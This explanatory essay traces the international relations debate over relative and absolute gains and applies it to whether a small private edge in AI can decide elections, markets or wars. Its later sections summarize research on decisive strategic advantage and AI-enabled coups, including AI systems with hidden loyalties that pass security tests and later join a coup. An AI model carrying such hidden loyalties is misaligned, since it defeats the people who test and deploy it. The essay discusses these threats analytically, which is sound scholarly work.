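# Relative and absolute gains from AI in contests for power

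## Relative and absolute gains in international relations theory

If artificial intelligence (AI) improves for every country, party and company at once, can one of them still lose because a rival's AI improved more? International relations scholars have debated the general form of this question since the late 1970s, mostly in relation to trade deals and weapons.

In international relations theory, an absolute gain is an improvement on an actor's own earlier position, and a relative gain is an improvement compared with a rival's position. The Open University's *Relative gains*, part of a course on China and the United States, explains that a state can ask whether a deal leaves it better off than before and whether it gained more than the other party. The answers can differ. If one country's economy grows by 3 percent in a year and its neighbour's by 6 percent, both have made an absolute gain,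 but the first has suffered a relative loss. Relative gains are also harder to measure. As *If You Want to Prosper Accept Decline* (1996) points out, absolute gains are the direct benefits of cooperating, whereas a relative gain is a difference, so a state has to estimate its rival's benefits as well as its own, and the rival may prefer to hide them.

A contest is a struggle over a prize that one side can win only if another does not, such as territory, an office or a customer. A situation is zero-sum when every gain to one side is an equal loss to the other. A contest need not be zero-sum, as war shows most clearly. Suppose two states fight over territory worth 1. The first wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 0.05 in the same units by fighting. The first state can expect 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55 from the war and the second 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. Those add up to 0.9, so fighting destroys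 value equal to a tenth of the prize. Any peaceful split that gives the first state more than 0.55 and less than 0.65 would leave both better off.

Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general form of this bargaining range as p − c_A to p + c_B, where p is the first state's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are the two sides' costs of war. As long as war has any cost, the range contains a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes how, from the mid-1990s on, scholars adopted this view in place of an older one in which states simply seek victory. The newer view treats war as a failure of bargaining that leaves everyone worse off than under some agreement they might have reached. Although the states are competing for territory, the war is negative-sum overall, and a state can beat its rival and still end up poorer than if neither had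 fought. The Open University's *Forms of interdependence* distinguishes negative-sum games from zero-sum and positive-sum ones.

### The realist case

The argument that states must watch relative gains comes from realism, a school of thought that starts from anarchy, by which realists mean that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises or protect them from attack. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that an insecure state considering a mutually profitable deal must ask not only whether both sides will gain but also "Who will gain more?" If the gains split two to one, the state with the larger share may use it to damage or destroy the other. This concern arises even if neither side has bad intentions today, because each is unsure what the other will want and do later.

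Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, used this argument to attack liberal institutionalism, a rival school whose members accept that states live in anarchy but still expect a good deal of cooperation. The institutionalists worried mainly about cheating, because with nobody to enforce contracts, a partner may take the benefits and not deliver. Grieco replied that anarchy creates a second problem even if nobody cheats. A partner that keeps every promise can still gain more from the deal, and since war is always possible, it could use that added strength against the other state. Grieco therefore called states "defensive positionalists", claiming only that they all fear falling behind, though some may also want to get ahead of others for its own sake.

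Grieco put this into a formula for how much a state values a deal:

$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's payoff, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If k is zero, the state considers only its own payoff. If a deal has V = 10 and W = 14, the gap is 4. With k = 1, the deal is worth 10 − 1 × 4 = 6 to the state, which accepts it. With k = 3, the deal is worth 10 − 3 × 4 = −2, and the state rejects it even though it would have become richer. The state is indifferent when k equals V divided by the gap, which is 2.5 here.

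The same formula also implies that a small side-payment can win over a state that dislikes gaps, a point that discussions of realism tend to skip. If the partner hands over an amount t, the state's own payoff rises by t and the gap shrinks by 2t. With k = 3 the deal is then worth −2 + 7t, so a transfer of about 0.3 out of the partner's 14 is enough to rescue it. States do use such payments. Grieco's examples include the subsidies that drew Italy and Ireland into the European Monetary System, and Sweden's offer of most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would largely support Norwegian industrial projects.

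Grieco held that k is always above zero, even between allies, and that it varies with the relationship. It should be larger between old adversaries and where the payoffs convert more easily into capabilities. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists agree that states worry more about relative gains when they face a powerful and antagonistic rival, and less with partners that pose little threat.

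Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted the realist premises but thought Grieco too pessimistic. One of his objections is that Grieco's formula conflicts with Grieco's own verbal rule, which says that a state refuses to cooperate when its partner gains more. If V = 25, W = 60 and k = 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state accepts. Lieshout counted this against the formula, but it seems at least as reasonable to count it against the verbal rule, since a government that rejected every deal in which its partner gained even slightly more would sign very few treaties.

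Lieshout's other, more serious objection is that neither the rule nor the formula compares the deal with what happens if the state stays out. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally profits far more from it. The comparison can also matter without an enemy. In the example above, with k = 3, the state values the deal at −2 and refuses because it assumes that refusing is worth zero. Refusing is worth zero only if it also stops the partner from gaining. If the partner can collect its 14 elsewhere, staying out is worth 0 − 3 × 14 = −42, so the state does better by signing, and its reason to sign gets stronger as k rises.

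### The institutionalist case

Grieco was attacking the argument Robert Keohane made in *After Hegemony* (1984). Keohane started from the realists' own premises, that states are self-interested and that there is no world government, and argued that these premises do not justify the realists' pessimism about mutually beneficial cooperation.

The standard tool was the prisoner's dilemma. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (Miller, 2025) gives a version in which each of two players loses 1 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 10. Defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does, since losing nothing is better than losing 1, and losing 5 is better than losing 10. So both defect and lose 5, although each would have lost only 1 if both had cooperated.

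If the game is repeated for three rounds, each player loses 15 in total if both always defect and 3 if both always cooperate. But a fixed, known number of rounds isn't enough by itself to sustain cooperation. Both players defect in the last round because nothing follows it, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Cooperation can be sustained in an open-ended relationship in which each player will answer a defection by defecting from then on. Let w be the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to the current one. Cooperating forever means a total loss of 1/(1 − w). Defecting now means no loss in this round and a loss of 5w/(1 − w) afterwards. Cooperation is at least as good whenever 5w is 1 or more, that is, when the next round counts for at least a fifth as much as this one. That is not a demanding condition for governments that expect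 to deal with each other for decades.

Institutions are meant to make this kind of reciprocity work when a government may not know whether its partner has defected. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin, 1995) argues that they supply information, make agreements easier to reach, make commitments more credible and give states an obvious point to coordinate on. The essay answered the realist John Mearsheimer, who had written of the "false promise" of international institutions. Keohane and Martin replied that if institutions made no difference, governments that keep investing in them must be suffering from a collective delusion, which is hard to reconcile with the realist view of states as hard-headed.

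Keohane gave relative gains some weight, though less than Grieco wanted. In *After Hegemony* he accepted that they could block cooperation where states pursue positional goods such as status, which one state can have only by ranking above another. Charles Lipson, another institutionalist, accepted the same for security relationships. Realists and institutionalists therefore agreed that some dealings between states are contests, but disagreed about how far the contest spreads to others, including trade and technology.

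The simple prisoner's dilemma captures the risk of cheating but leaves out bargaining over terms, even though there is usually more than one possible deal. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) splits the problem into two linked phases: states first bargain over which arms, trade or environmental treaty to have, and then face the problem of enforcing it. The longer states expect to deal with each other, the easier enforcement becomes, for the reason just given. But the terms of the deal also matter for longer, which gives each side a motive to hold out for better ones. States that care only about their own payoffs may therefore fight hard over shares, and from outside this can look very much like a concern for relative gains.

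### When a partner's gain becomes a threat

By the end of the 1980s the argument had become a dispute about what states want, and it is not obvious what evidence could settle such a dispute. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, proposed a model in which states always care only about their absolute gains. The model instead varies the constraints they face, above all whether a state can use force without unacceptable losses.

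Miller explains Powell's approach by an analogy with economics. Economists assume that a firm maximizes profit whether it is a monopolist or has a thousand competitors. They explain differences in its behaviour by the market, not by different preferences. Powell treated states the same way, which makes concern for relative gains something to explain rather than assume.

For example, suppose two states each hold half of a prize worth 1, and each would have a 0.5 chance of winning a war fought now. They are considering a trade agreement that would benefit both, but one more than the other. If the state that gained more spent its extra wealth on its army, its chance of winning would rise to 0.6. (Contest success functions, formulas that turn contestants' strengths into chances of winning, describe how much a given advantage changes those chances.) If war costs that state 0.05, attacking is worth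 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.55, more than the 0.5 it already holds. If war costs it 0.15, attacking is worth 0.45, so it does better not to attack. It gains from attacking only if war costs it less than 0.10, the difference between its new chance of winning and its existing share.

The partner can make the same calculation before it signs the trade agreement. Suppose each state would lose 0.05 by fighting. The partner would then have to choose between fighting, which leaves it with 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35, and giving up some of the prize to avoid war. The stronger state will insist on at least 0.55 and might get as much as 0.65, so the partner would lose between 0.05 and 0.15 of the prize even if there is no war. It should refuse the agreement unless its profit from trade exceeds that loss. If the stronger state would instead lose 0.15 by fighting, it cannot credibly threaten war, and the partner should accept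 any profit, however lopsided the deal. The partner's preferences are the same in both cases, but an observer would probably call it a realist state after seeing only the refusal and a liberal one after seeing only the acceptance.

Powell (1996) later stated the condition more generally: the probability of war depends on the disparity between the distribution of power and the existing distribution of benefits. When the two nearly match, a state can expect to gain less by fighting than it would lose. A big gain for one side is therefore dangerous only if it creates a mismatch between what a state could now take by force and what it has. That mismatch can be removed by redistributing the benefits or by limiting the state's power.

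Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, pursued the second option and asked why a rising state does not limit its own future strength to reassure the others. States sometimes do this, by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning armament programmes. In the trade example, a believable promise to keep the new wealth out of the army would hold the chance of winning at 0.5 and make the deal safe to sign. But if the partner cannot check where the money goes, or the state can go back on its promise once it is rich, the partner still has reason to fear the deal.

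Miller would go further than Powell and drop the distinction altogether. He argues that all gains are relative from a bargaining perspective, because anything important enough to fight over can be divided, and a larger share for one side means a smaller share for the other. His example is the 1993 agreement between China and India over their disputed border, which confirmed the line that China had largely imposed. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, whatever goodwill followed. The argument seems right about the border itself, but it leaves out other gains. Two states that divide territory peacefully also divide the savings from avoiding a war, which in the earlier example were a tenth of the whole prize. Trade is even further from a fixed sum, since the amount to divide depends on whether the parties reach a deal. Miller's broader objection, that a repeated prisoner's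 dilemma is the wrong game where one side can eliminate the other, is harder to dismiss, because that game assumes both players will be around for the next round.

### Counting the rivals

Powell studied what a rival can do with its gain, while Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, studied how the number of rivals matters. For the sake of argument, Snidal accepted the realists' strongest assumption, that states care only about how they compare with others, and worked out its implications.

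With two such states, one's score is V − W and the other's is W − V. These always add up to zero, so every game between them is zero-sum, no matter how much wealth it would create. In Miller's prisoner's dilemma, each player would save four units if both cooperated instead of defecting, but this saving doesn't affect their scores because they end up level either way. Neither player therefore has any reason to want cooperation, and no amount of repetition or monitoring can change that.

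This stops being true when there is a third state. If two of the three make a deal that gives them 10 each and the third nothing, each partner is level with the other and 10 ahead of the outsider, an average lead of 5. Both sign because the deal puts them ahead of the outsider, although neither cares about its own wealth. The following averages extend the arithmetic to larger groups and to the uneven deal from earlier, in which one partner gets 10 and the other 14.

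| Number of states | Average lead of each partner, 10 and 10 | Average lead of the smaller gainer, 10 and 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −4 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 11 | 9 | 8.6 |

The smaller gainer in the uneven deal would refuse it in a world of two states but accept it in a world of three. With eleven states, its average lead is close to its absolute gain of 10, so a state that cares only about gaps behaves almost like one that ignores them. The outsider falls behind both partners, which gives it a strong reason to seek a deal of its own. In a system with many states, the fear of relative losses can therefore push states towards cooperating.

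Snidal also found that, even between two states, the pursuit of relative gains does much less damage to cooperation if the underlying situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. He concluded that relative gains cannot support the realist critique as a general theory, though they may shape the pattern of cooperation where a small number of states matter most.

That last qualification matters because the averages in the table treat every rival as equally important, and real governments don't. In the example with three states and the 10-and-14 deal, the smaller gainer might put a weight of 0.9 on its partner and 0.1 on the outsider, because only the partner has an army that could reach it. Its weighted lead is then 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 10 = −2.6, so it refuses the deal. It would refuse whenever the weight on its partner was above about 0.71. So a world of nearly two hundred states can behave like a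 world of two if one rivalry dominates the rest. The result depends on how many states would be dangerous if they gained a lead, which may be far fewer than the total.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated each other directly in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco charged that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist arguments. Snidal answered with a proof that the effect of relative gains still shrinks as the number of states grows when he drops the assumptions Grieco disliked. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but thought it left out important sources of sensitivity to gaps in gains besides the use of force. Powell replied by defending the value of trying different assumptions about preferences and constraints.

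One further source might be unequal dependence, which the Open University course mentions. If two states come to depend on each other unequally, the less dependent one can threaten to cut the other off. China and the United States have both long worried about their access to oil for this reason. The threat doesn't require an invasion, so it isn't limited by the cost of war, the key quantity in Powell's example. Powell's framework could probably account for this by replacing the cost of war with the cost of an embargo. But the change matters in practice, because embargoes cost much less than wars and states can use them against their friends.

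By the end of the exchange, the dispute had narrowed considerably. Powell and Snidal each presented their work as drawing on both realism and liberalism, and the remaining disagreement was about how often, and through which channels, one partner's larger gain harms the other state.

### A test on technology

Grieco said that convincing support for realism should come from cases where the theory is least likely to succeed, which he took to be economic relations among the advanced industrial countries. These countries were mostly allies, rich and in no danger of fighting each other. If even they gave up absolute gains for fear that a partner would gain more, the effect must be strong.

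In *Do Relative Gains Matter?*, Michael Mastanduno (1991) applied a similar test to the United States and Japan. Japan depended on American protection, so by the cost-of-war logic its gains should have troubled Washington very little. But Japan's industrial policy, the government's effort to build up chosen industries, had helped its firms catch up with or overtake American ones in several technologies, and by the late 1980s many Americans saw this as a question of power. In *Industrial Competitiveness and American National Security*, Borrus and Zysman (1990) warned that relative economic decline and failing technological leadership would soon undermine the exercise of American power. Mastanduno examined the US government's response in three industries.

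The dispute over fighter aircraft came closest to an ordinary security issue. In 1988 Japan and the United States agreed to jointly develop a new Japanese fighter, the FSX, based on the American F-16. Critics in Congress and the Commerce Department objected that Japan would use American know-how to build an aerospace industry that would later compete with Boeing and others. In 1989 the new administration of George H. W. Bush reopened the agreement, obtained firmer guarantees on the American share of the work and tightened the limits on which technology Japan would receive. In the satellite dispute, the United States used the threat of trade sanctions to make Japan open its public purchasing to foreign suppliers. American satellite makers were well ahead at the time, and Japan was using that purchasing to build up its own industry.

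High-definition television (HDTV) drew the most dramatic forecasts. Crane compared advanced television to part of a food chain because it was linked to many other industries, and argued that the government's choice of a system could secure a technology base for the future or harm the economy and national security. Advocates of an industrial programme feared that whoever made the new sets would come to lead in displays and semiconductors, and eventually in military electronics. The Bush administration declined to mount the programme they wanted.

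Mastanduno concluded that relative gains did matter, though not uniformly. American officials worried about them in all three industries, but the worry shaped policy only in aircraft and satellites. In HDTV, officials who distrusted industrial policy on principle prevailed. Neither camp's theory fully explains this. An institutionalist would not expect the United States to pressure a close ally over who gained more from a joint aircraft. A strict realist would expect the same response in all three cases, since the pressures of anarchy were the same in each industry. The cases fit better with Grieco's point that force is not the only thing that makes states sensitive to gaps in gains. But none of the models accounts for the internal arguments that determine whether a government acts on that sensitivity.

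The sample is small, with three industries and one pair of countries, and all three cases come from a few years when American fear of Japan was near its height. Still, they show that governments can act on relative gains in technology even when war is out of the question. In hindsight, the fears look overstated. Japan had invested for years in an analogue HDTV standard, which digital systems then made obsolete. Beltz, a critic of American plans for HDTV, thought this kind of failure was to be expected because, while a planner can count foreign tanks, commercial success depends on consumers' taste for products that don't exist yet and on technical change that comes at an erratic pace. The FSX became the F-2, of which Japan built fewer than a hundred at great expense, and the project did not produce a rival to Boeing.

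### The conditions that the debate left behind

This debate produced a set of conditions under which a state has reason to worry about a partner's larger gain. Analysts can check whether each condition holds for a particular technology and pair of rivals. By the end of the debate, hardly anyone argued that states always care about relative gains, or that they never do.

For relative gains to matter much, a competitor must have few important rivals. In Snidal's analysis, a state that falls behind one partner may still get ahead of everyone else, which makes the loss less serious unless that partner is the only rival it fears. This condition is probably easier to meet in other kinds of contest than in international politics. Most elections for a single office come down to two candidates, and a gain that helps both equally does not change who wins.

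The side that pulls ahead must also be able to use its lead without losing too much in the process. Between states this means force, a credible threat of force, or a less risky measure such as cutting off supplies. Nuclear weapons make war far more destructive, so by Powell's logic they should make nuclear-armed states less worried about each other's gains, at least as far as invasion is concerned. In an election or a market, a lead can mostly be used without force. The candidate with more votes takes office and the firm with a better product wins customers without having to threaten anyone.

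Finally, the gain has to convert into power over the thing in dispute. Game Theory 101's *The Relative Gains Problem* gives a simple example in which a state can spend the surplus from trade on schools, parks and health care or on military technology. If the state gains 4 more than its rival, putting a twentieth of any gain into arms adds 0.2 to its military lead, while putting in half adds 2. Conversion also takes time, which gives the other side a chance to respond. American officials assumed that leadership in television sets would convert quickly into leadership in military electronics, and this was the weakest step in their reasoning. For AI, conversion may well be the most disputed step. The normal-technology view holds that human and institutional change sets the pace of AI's effects, and much of that view amounts to a claim that conversion is slow.

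## The case that a small private edge in AI can decide contests

If power over a disputed prize comes only from slow, society-wide adoption of AI, an army or a political party has little to fear from a rival whose AI is slightly better. The opposing case is that one determined organisation can turn a lead into results quickly, and that a small lead may be enough when the contest is close. It has four premises:

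- Contests reward rank, not level. A party that improves its campaign with AI still loses if its opponent improves more.
- The leader stays ahead even though everyone else can soon do what the leader could do a year ago.
- A single organisation can use its lead without waiting for the rest of society to adopt AI.
- Winning one contest may change the rules of the next, so that a brief lead has lasting effects.

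The premise about rank is partly true by definition, since only one side can win a contest. How often the side with better AI wins is an empirical question, and the other three premises are entirely empirical. No single author seems to have combined all four premises. I reconstructed the full argument from several people's work, and none of them should be assumed to endorse all of it.

### How capabilities spread while the leader stays ahead

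The AI version of the argument goes back to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which examines how cheaper training of AI models affects different developers. It builds on a 2020 analysis by Tucker and colleagues of what happens when models need less data.

Their model starts with a developer that spends i dollars on compute, the processing power used for training. Hardware price performance, f_h, converts the dollars into a number of operations. Algorithmic efficiency, f_a, converts the operations into performance, p. Together they make up compute efficiency, f_c:

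$$p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

Performance here means only something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. Capability, meaning what the model can do in the world, is harder to quantify and can appear abruptly while performance rises smoothly.

A given level of AI performance gets cheaper over time. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, those trends would cut costs by a factor of about 160 over four years. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, fell by a factor of about 200, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

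Falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance requires less money, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys more performance, including for the richest developer. The paper illustrates these effects with three kinds of developer, which reach the same capability one after another. As a made-up example, suppose that efficiency improves tenfold in each period and that every tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a model's score. Three developers spend a constant $100 million, $10 million and $1 million, and a useful capability requires a score of 30.

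| Period | Cost of a score of 30 | Score for $100 million | Score for $10 million | Score for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | $100 million | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | $10 million | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | $1 million | 50 | 40 | 30 |

By period 3, the smallest developer can do what only the largest could do in period 1, and the number of developers with the capability has risen from none to all three. But the smallest is still 20 points behind the largest, as it was at the start, so its position in a head-to-head contest has not improved.

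The constant gap comes from the assumption that each tenfold increase is worth the same 10 points. If returns diminished faster, the gap would shrink. But whoever spends most would still stay first, as long as all developers have the same f_c and more money always buys at least a little more performance. The model therefore gives stronger support to the premise that the leader stays ahead than to any claim about the size of the lead.

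A shrinking gap matters less if the contest rewards even a tiny lead. Pilz and colleagues briefly argue that in zero-sum competition, where value comes solely from performing better than an opponent, a leader may keep dominating with only a marginal advantage. Their first example is algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can exploit small market inefficiencies before others do. The others are law, where the aim is to defeat the other side's argument, and entertainment, where companies compete for a fixed pool of attention. A footnote adds that these markets may still grow as models improve, so they need not be strictly zero-sum.

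The passage gives no measurements, and its examples aren't equally strong. Trading is the clearest, because the first order to arrive can take the whole opportunity, however narrow the margin. In court, a small edge should matter mainly in close cases, because the facts and the law may favour one side so heavily that a slightly better argument changes nothing. Audiences divide their attention among many shows, and a slightly better one may get only a slightly larger share.

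### Ceilings, secrecy and spending

Pilz and colleagues describe several conditions under which the leader's advantage would fade. The most important is a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can gain almost nothing by improving them. In the example above, if scores over 40 made no practical difference, the $100 million developer would stop gaining in period 2. The $10 million developer would catch up in period 3 and the $1 million developer in period 4.

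Ceilings are probably less common in contests than in ordinary tasks, because an opponent can make the task harder. One of the paper's examples of a practical ceiling is a content filter that already catches most harmful phrases. But the filter stays near its ceiling only if the people trying to get past it don't find new phrases. Contests can still have ceilings. The strongest chess programs usually draw against each other from the normal starting position, although some are measurably better.

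Thresholds benefit the leader. If a small increase in performance unlocks a new capability, such as writing text good enough for a chatbot, only the largest investors will have it at first. A modest lead in performance can then give them a monopoly on a useful capability until the access effect ends it.

The basic model also assumes that spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions. The gap widens when leading developers have larger budgets or keep their methods secret. OpenAI, for example, published details of GPT-2's design in 2019 but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Companies narrow the gap when they sell access to their models, and some also release the models' parameters for anyone to run. Spies may also steal the parameters. If a company sells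 its best model to both sides of a contest, its lead over other developers gives neither side an edge.

Events since 2023 fit both effects. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million in rented computing, for a model that outperformed the original GPT-4 on most standard tests. GPT-4 had reportedly cost up to $100 million. The two figures don't cover the same things, and DeepSeek's leaves out earlier research and experiments, but it is clear enough that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell. Meanwhile, the leading companies spent more. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive models had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a $100 million run in 2023 would correspond to one of about $1.4 billion in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet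 and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, more than twice their 2023 total, much of it for AI data centres.

Spending does not prove that a lead will last. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that rivals now replicate AI advances in months or even weeks because the underlying ideas spread so easily, whereas earlier military technologies took years or decades to replicate. This is compatible with Pilz and colleagues' model, since a follower that copies every advance within two months may still remain two months behind forever. Whether a two-month lead matters depends on the contest.

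### Winning one contest and dominating the world

Much of the writing about AI and power concerns a far larger claim. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the relevant chapter, Katja Grace explains that the answer depends on the gap between the leading project and the rest. The gap is likely to be larger if AI goes quickly from modest to vastly superhuman abilities, because a project that starts this transition only slightly late might still be far behind when the leader finishes.

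The leader could then use its position to form what Bostrom (2017) calls a singleton, a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton could be a dictatorship, but many people could also share control of it.

Whether a strategic advantage is decisive depends on relative gains. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. A decisive advantage is especially hard to gain over nuclear-armed states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks superintelligence would provide a military advantage that "would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents".

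In Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that such an advantage is unlikely for a small group, because new technologies usually spread and a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Even then, its output would be only about $10 trillion, roughly an eighth of the world economy at the time.

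Christiano's argument is a good one against the idea that a small team could take over the world, but it has little bearing on whether a small edge can win one close contest. If two campaigns each have a billion dollars, then other things being equal, one needs only to be slightly more productive than the other to win, not to outproduce the world.

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo 2019) compares the war-making ability of countries using Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means winning about 90 percent of the time. For a decisive strategic advantage, an actor would need a lead of about that size over the rest of the world combined. A 35-point lead over a single opponent is far easier to get, but it gives only a 55 percent chance of winning. In a hundred contests between otherwise equal sides, it would change the result of about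 five. On this scale, a small edge can therefore decide a contest in the sense that it sometimes changes the result, but the side with the edge can't expect to win nearly every time. In other contests, a small lead may raise the chance of winning more than it does in chess.

Kokotajlo's argument was about dominance. He supposed that AI would bring something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else during the original Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough in the faster version. Technology projects often have leads of that length. If the leading project kept its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's public ones, its lead should grow.

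In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo retracted a key step because he had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. If the leader has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals discover 100 ideas a year, they need three years to catch up. If AI speeds them up to 1,000 a year, they need less than four months. A project could accumulate more secrets and still see its lead in time shrink, especially if most progress came from public work that helped everyone. Kokotajlo still thought that the lead needed for dominance also gets shorter as progress speeds up, so the correction doesn't rule out dominance, but it removes the reason to expect that a small early lead will grow into it.

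A lead that lasts only four months can be enough to decide a contest with a fixed date. A party whose AI is better in September and October benefits in a November election even if its opponent catches up by Christmas. The same lead in March might not help at all. A short lead also makes private use more important, because a party with only four months has to use its AI almost at once.

### Using a lead without waiting for society

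The most developed published argument for fast private use comes from critics of the normal-technology view. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the writer Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the wrong adopters. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow adoption included software that hospitals use to predict sepsis and that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Hospitals and courts are cautious, but Alexander and colleagues expect the most aggressive adopters to determine how fast AI spreads.

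In their scenario, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies are skilled users of their own models and face little regulation. The reply cites a survey in which 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and contracts worth $800 million that the US Defense Department signed with four AI developers in 2025. Alexander and colleagues accept that some institutions will resist AI as long as possible, just as some government archives still resist computers. They think this matters less than the fact that the elected leader those archivists ultimately work for may have won office through skilled use of Twitter.

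That remark comes close to the relative-gains objection. The politician only had to be better at Twitter than the other candidates, and the archives didn't have to modernise for that to happen. But the reply doesn't develop the point, and its figures measure how much people use AI, not how far ahead of their opponents they are. If the staff of both parties use the same public chatbot, neither party has gained on the other. Rapid adoption of public tools may even reduce an edge one side used to have. The argument works only if a contestant has something its opponent can't get, or makes better use of something they both have.

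Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examined the extreme version of exclusive access in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They start from the fact that seizing a state has always required help. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep working, and enough people have to go along for the coup to succeed. AI that can do this work removes the need to persuade them. The authors describe three ways in which a small group, or one person, could exploit this:

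- A head of state or military leader replaces human personnel with AI systems that are loyal only to that leader.
- Someone at an AI developer builds secret loyalties into systems that others then deploy, such as military robots that pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few people in a company or government get exclusive access to AI that surpasses humans in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.

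Exclusive access is the clearest example of how a lead could matter without broad adoption, because the group would not need hospitals, courts or most businesses to use AI. Replacing soldiers or planting disloyal robots, by contrast, works only after an army has handed important jobs to machines, and under the normal-technology view that sort of high-stakes adoption should be slow. The edge is not small in any of the three cases. The paper is about AI that can outperform human experts, and a group that alone controlled such a system would have an enormous advantage in some areas. The paper supports the idea that private use can be enough, but it offers much less evidence on whether a slight lead would be.

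Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over other people's resistance. Power in this sense is partly relative, because the same AI gives its owner less power if those who resist have it too. They count a concentration of power as extreme only if AI enables a small group to gain power, the group uses it to severely disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

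A small group might get better AI than everyone else gradually, as a company or country builds up a lead. It might also do so rapidly, if its AI starts to improve itself, or at once, if it steals or seizes control of a system. Hardware could also give a group an edge. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these companies are suppliers. Nvidia sells to companies that compete with each other, and the three cloud companies rent out computing to many customers. Their shares therefore indicate who could cut others off more than who is ahead in any particular contest.

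Stead and Hobbs also point out that actors with the same AI may benefit from it very unequally. A government with a large security service can combine AI with informants, police and prisons to repress its citizens, who may have the same model but none of those resources. The government can therefore gain relative to its citizens even when both use the same model, though its advantage then doesn't come from a private edge in AI.

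Bostrom's 2017 paper considers the opposite policy, sharing AI openly. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences come mainly from computing power and data, so the race becomes closer and a small group is less likely to monopolise the benefits. He notes an exception when computing power is already plentiful and only one final idea is missing, because open research then lets a small group add that idea to everyone else's work and take the lead.

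### When a victory changes the next contest

A lead that lasts a few months would still matter for years if its holder could use one victory to make the next one easier. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the most far-reaching version, in which a state with a decisive advantage from superintelligence could replace anarchy among states, the starting point of realism, with hierarchy. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, the leading actor could plausibly at some point consolidate its advantage indefinitely. Stead and Hobbs describe a slower route, in which a capability lead reinforces itself until rival countries or companies can no longer mount the challenges that used to bring down leaders.

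Victories can also build on each other without superintelligence. A party that wins an election may redraw districts or change voting rules, and a company that wins customers can spend the profits on its next product. Suppose two parties fight three elections, and better AI gives one of them a 55 percent chance in each. If the elections are independent, that party wins all three about 17 percent of the time and its rival about 9 percent. If each victory instead adds ten percentage points to the winner's chance in the next election, the party with better AI wins all three about 27 percent of the time and its rival about 16 percent. The chance that either party wins all three therefore rises from about 26 percent to 43 percent.

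Carry-over thus makes an early edge more valuable, but it also benefits the rival if the rival wins first, which happens 45 percent of the time. Under these conditions, a small lead makes the first election much more important to both sides without making the leading side safe.

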